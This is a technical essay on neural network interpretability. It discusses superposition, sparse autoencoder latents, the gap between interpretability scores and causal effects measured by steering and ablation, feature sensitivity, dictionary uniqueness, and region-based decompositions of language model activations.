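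A layer with two neurons, measured before any nonlinearity, can represent two features, water and brick, along the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. An image with only water, at strength 2, has activations $(1.41, 1.41)$, and an image with only brick at the same strength has $(1.41, -1.41)$. Neuron 1 responds identically to both images, and neuron 2 responds equally strongly but with opposite signs, so both neurons are polysemantic. Projecting the activations onto the water and brick directions gives 2 and 0 for the water image and 0 and 2 for the brick image, so the directions separate the features perfectly. Yet the features are orthogonal, and there are only as many features as neurons.

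A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately favours features that align with the axes, but this effect can be weak. If two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000. Misalignment does the most harm on those inputs, so regularisation or gradient noise may easily outweigh the benefit of removing the misalignment.

Some computations even favour neurons that mix their inputs. A network with one hidden layer can multiply two numbers by using the identity

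$$xy = \frac{(x + y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x - y)^2}{4}$$

and approximating each square with ReLU neurons. A neuron that responds to $x + y$ fires when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could also say that $x + y$ is the network's real feature and that the observer has the wrong concepts. The same could happen with a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. It would rise when the system warms up and also when two gases mix, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see two unrelated causes.

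Polysemantic neurons can also arise because features do not lie along any direction. Researchers at Conjecture found that multiplying one layer's activations in Inception v1 by a constant changed what later layers detected. If a concept were only a direction, rescaling should change only its intensity. A layer might also use a dense code, such as ten on-off neurons that give each of 1,024 memorised items a different pattern, so that every neuron is on for 512 unrelated items. The known constructions of this type need implausibly precise weights, so trained networks probably do not use them in pure form.

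GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The others might have several meanings, one unfamiliar meaning or none, and a low score does not distinguish between these cases.

Counting interpretable latents is not enough to show superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the six features are orthogonal and the layer has six neurons, the larger SAE has more interpretable latents than the layer has dimensions, even though the layer has no superposition.

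The sparsity penalty encourages these combinations. If colour and shape each have strength 1 along orthogonal unit directions, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the combined vector. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Evidence for superposition would have to show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. One test is to search for the best rotation of the layer's axes, as De Varda and colleagues did for linguistic features, and see whether a larger dictionary still scores higher on new data. So far the scores give little support for superposition, since Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with half as many latents as the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Another test is to vary one input feature at a time and check whether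 the number of directions that respond separately exceeds the number of dimensions, which the nine colour-shape latents would fail.

Interference would be a third kind of evidence. In the toy network that stored five features as a pentagon, a feature of strength 1 also produces a response of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. So a crowded layer should make characteristic errors when many features are present together, unless later layers filter out small responses. Researchers could look for these errors by combining concepts that rarely occur together.

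The best argument for superposition does not depend on interpretability scores. A language model with a few thousand dimensions has to distinguish far more words, people and places than it has dimensions. Most of them are absent from any given text, so nearly orthogonal directions are an efficient way to store them. A dictionary is also useful if the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, because an SAE can learn orthogonal directions too. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

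### From a high score to use by the network

Most interpretability scores depend only on the inputs and the layer's activations. Randomizing the weights in every later layer would leave these scores unchanged, so they cannot show that the network uses a direction.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer in which two coordinates always have the same value, $x_1 = x_2$, and the output is $F(x) = x_2$. The two axes have the same activation profile and top examples, and therefore the same score. But changing $x_1$ alone has no effect on the output, while changing $x_2$ alone changes the output by the same amount.

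To detect the difference, researchers have to intervene on the model. They can remove a direction's contribution (ablation), add more of it (steering), or replace an activation with its value from another input (patching). For example, if patching in a value from "the capital of Italy is" makes the model answer "Rome" to a question about France, the patched part of the network carries information about the country. Gradient methods estimate the effects of these interventions without running each one.

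For an intervention that adds $\Delta(x)$ to the activations $x$, the gradient estimate is

$$\alpha = \mathrm{E}\big[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\big],$$

where $F$ is the output of interest. In the example, $\nabla F = (0, 1)$, so a step of length one along the first axis gets an estimate of 0 and the same step along the second gets 1. One backward pass per prompt provides the gradient for every direction in the layer, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. The estimate is only exact for small changes. Large interventions bring problems of their own, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, because they can produce activations that the network never encounters in normal use.

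Colin and colleagues used gradients to check the importance of their dictionary elements, and Dey and colleagues ablated principal components. Neither group examined whether a higher interpretability score predicts a larger or more useful effect.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAE latents with higher interpretability scores are more useful for steering. It trains 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each has about 16,000 latents. The interpretability score is a form of detection, computed on 1,000 latents per SAE. The steering test uses 100 of these latents, ten instructions and six steering strengths, with the same 0-to-2 score as AxBench.

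The study then compares every pair of SAEs and checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Its measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

with a correction for ties. Over 4,005 pairs it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs.

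The relationship varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents, 0.18 at 160, and slightly negative at 520 and 820, although each of these groups has only 15 SAEs. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, and its interval included zero. Some of the overall association may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores.

These figures compare whole SAEs. Within a single SAE, the latents with the clearest explanations could be much better or worse for steering than the average latent.

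The study also tried to select the latents that steer best. It measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words, and kept the latents that caused large changes in either direction. The table compares this rule with the output score from Arad and colleagues.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
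| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the procedure tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Even so, the difference between latents in one dictionary is clearly large.

According to the abstract, the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection. This claim is based on a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the *percentage gain* from selection. An SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so this result does not show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected latents steer.

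Guo and colleagues studied a different kind of score, which measures how closely a latent's activity follows the model's behaviour. They measured this behaviour as the model's log-probability for the correct answer. They used four language models, each with one SAE, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

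For each selected latent, they fitted a linear probe that predicts this output from the activations' projection onto the latent's direction. The probe's slope is the effect expected from the association alone. The gradient estimate for a step along the same direction had a median size of only 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model. When they steered with small steps, the change matched the gradient estimate almost exactly, but at five times a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

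Ablation gave a similar result. When removing a latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. These predictions were common because the probe read only the last token and many latents acted earlier in the prompt.

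In one case, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

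They also prove that more careful statistics on the same data cannot solve the problem in general. Let $V$ be the space spanned by differences between the observed activation vectors, let $x_1$ be one of these vectors, and let $\zeta$ be any direction orthogonal to $V$. The functions

$$F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

agree on every observed input, but they respond differently to an intervention that moves the activations along $\zeta$. No statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs can tell which function the network implements. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering step lay outside it. Interpretability scores have even less to go on, because they do not include the output.

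Scores can still be useful despite this result. Guo and colleagues recommend using discovery scores to find candidates, then a gradient or an intervention to establish the effect. Defenders of SAEs can also point to the positive correlation in the pairwise study, which was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries. They can cite latents such as the one for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose explanation correctly predicted the effects of steering. On this view, researchers can use the score to narrow millions of latents to a list short enough to test.

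### From clear top examples to a clear concept

If all the top examples of a latent contain harmful requests, they show that strong activation indicates a harmful request, but not how many harmful requests fail to activate the latent. A researcher will probably call it a harmful-request latent anyway.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this second quantity, which they call sensitivity, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including ten from those that activate it most strongly. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages similar to these. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the latent.

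The test deliberately generates new texts directly from examples, without a written description of the latent. If a new text fit the description "dates" but did not activate the latent, either the description would be wrong or the latent would miss some dates, and the result would not show which. In preliminary experiments, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

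The main test used an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well on sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24). Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were at fault by having people compare them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged that 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The latents could still depend on a distinction that people overlook, in which case they represent a narrower concept than the examples suggest.

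Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Absorption is one likely cause. If one latent detects mathematics and another detects algebra, the sparsity penalty favours activating only the algebra latent on an algebra text. The mathematics latent then fails to activate on texts that clearly fit it, although its top examples remain coherent. Larger dictionaries have more specialised latents that can activate in place of general ones.

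Detection scores largely miss this failure because their positive examples are texts that already activate the latent. A mathematics text that doesn't activate it can appear only among the negative examples, and random sampling rarely selects one. When it does, the scorer's "yes" counts as an error in the explanation.

Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded when the surrounding text was cut to about 20 tokens. These conditions excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent SAE and 51% in the smaller ones. The figures therefore provide little evidence about latents that are rare or depend on long contexts.

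Top examples can also misrepresent a direction's weaker responses. Suppose a direction responds to lighthouses with an average of 10 and to grass with an average of 3. Lighthouses appear in one image in a thousand and grass in a fifth of all images. In a collection of 100,000 images, about 100 show a lighthouse, easily enough to fill the top 20. But lighthouses account for only

$$\frac{0.001 \times 10}{0.001 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 3} = 1.6\%$$

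of the direction's total response. Most of what the direction does concerns grass, which never appears among its top examples. The drop in human accuracy on less extreme images points to the same gap in real vision models.

The direction's apparent meaning also depends on the dataset. In a dataset without lighthouses, the top examples would all show grass. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in the language model BERT, where annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the sentences came from.

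This criticism applies only partly to SAE latents. Their thresholds remove many of the weak responses that a dense direction would have, and Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity in only a minority of the latents they tested. They suggest that the test could also be extended to neurons with a threshold. Comparing neurons and latents on both sensitivity and interpretability would show whether latents are easier to interpret because they cover fewer cases.

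### From a high average to the right decomposition

Researchers who train a dictionary often hope it will list the network's features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of units that cannot be divided further. An average interpretability score does not measure any of these properties.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested uniqueness in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine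 of at least 0.7 in each case.

SAEs from different training runs on the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Even with nine training runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well. One unmatched latent, which detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to parts of words, often in other languages. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a second training run would find the same latent.

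SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for smaller SAEs of the first kind on GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. Several latents in one SAE could jointly represent what a single latent represents in another, so unmatched latents do not prove that one SAE has information the other lacks.

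Some ambiguities would remain even with perfect training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together unless one makes further assumptions. If both have strength $a$, then

$$a\,d_1 + a\,d_2 = a\,(d_1 + d_2),$$

and one latent along $d_1 + d_2$ reconstructs the activations as well as two separate ones. Its top examples would be perfectly coherent. An intervention could still reveal a difference if later layers read only $d_1$.

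Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error adds information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that increases the error duplicates information it already represents. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on a layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

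Many latents from the larger dictionaries were new in this sense, so the smaller dictionaries were missing features. Others overlapped with latents in the smaller dictionaries, and some resembled several of those at once and looked like combinations of them, as in the colour-shape example.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether such latents could be broken down. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, all of which are as interpretable as "Einstein" itself. Likewise, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries in the colour-shape example could both get perfect scores. We therefore cannot tell from the score which level of detail the network works with.

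An average over latents also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to represent. A dictionary of ten latents that each detect one digit could have an average score of 1 and still reconstruct almost none of the layer's activity. The neurons together specify the activation vector exactly, so comparing their average score with that of the latents compares a complete description of the layer with a partial one.

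Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the original activations, so SAEs seem to miss some structure systematically. What they miss also depends on their training data. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chatbot conversations did.

Both groups of critics still see a use for dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher who wants to monitor one behaviour needs a latent that tracks it reliably, whether or not another training run would find the same one. Ruling out a behaviour is harder, because the dictionary may have missed the relevant feature.

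### Regions and subspaces

Every score discussed so far ranks inputs by a single number, on the assumption that one dimension is enough to represent a concept. Days of the week are a known exception. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented them as points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The direction would score well because its top examples would all mention Monday, but distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday takes a second dimension.

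Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore divide activation space into regions and describe the variation inside each one. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, models an activation vector in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions of variation, $z$ gives the position along them and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training starts from K-means clusters, then adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

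Rotating the ten directions within their subspace, and the position $z$ with them, leaves the model unchanged. Individual columns of $W_k$ therefore have no fixed meaning, and the subspace should be interpreted as a whole. The same ambiguity exists between neurons and rotated axes, but this method leaves it unresolved instead of picking out the right axes.

Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One region covered film and book genres. Moving activations towards its centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", while moving them within the region favoured fantasy, television or spy stories. Broader themes often spread over several regions. Of the 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

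They also tested whether the method isolates information that the network uses. Like the causal editing test for SAEs with frozen parts, the benchmark replaces parts of a decomposition with their values from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Its tasks cover geographical facts, such as a city's continent, and multiple-choice questions. The regions beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, by about 4 to 15 points. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the continent task was 85.7% with regions and 71.7% with SAE latents. The best supervised method beat the regions on six of the eight combinations.

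Some tasks depended on position within a region. Using only the region centres reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 80% to 39% but hardly changed performance on the geographical facts. A direction towards the centre of a cluster would therefore be enough for only some variables.

Steering by moving activations towards a region's centre gave a median score roughly double that of SAE latents on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, except at one layer. Prompting and ReFT-r1 still scored better than both methods. Part of the gain could come from the intervention itself, since moving towards a point differs from adding a direction.

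The paper's largest difference is in interpretability, where regions score 0.96 and SAEs 0.29. The score is the share of a decomposition, weighted by size, that judges considered interpretable in context. But the judges applied a different test to each. For movements within a region, annotators decided whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. For SAE latents, a language model decided whether an existing description fitted the text. Nearest neighbours are likely to have something in common in any layer that keeps similar texts close together, so the scores do not show that regions are three times as interpretable.

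Dictionary methods can also represent multidimensional concepts. Researchers found the weekday circle by grouping SAE latents that jointly represent it, so a dictionary can contain the right subspace even when no single latent does. Researchers must then work out which latents belong together, whereas a mixture of factor analysers learns the grouping in training. A fair comparison of the two would require a score for groups, such as how well people can predict where a new input lies within a subspace after seeing examples from different parts of it.
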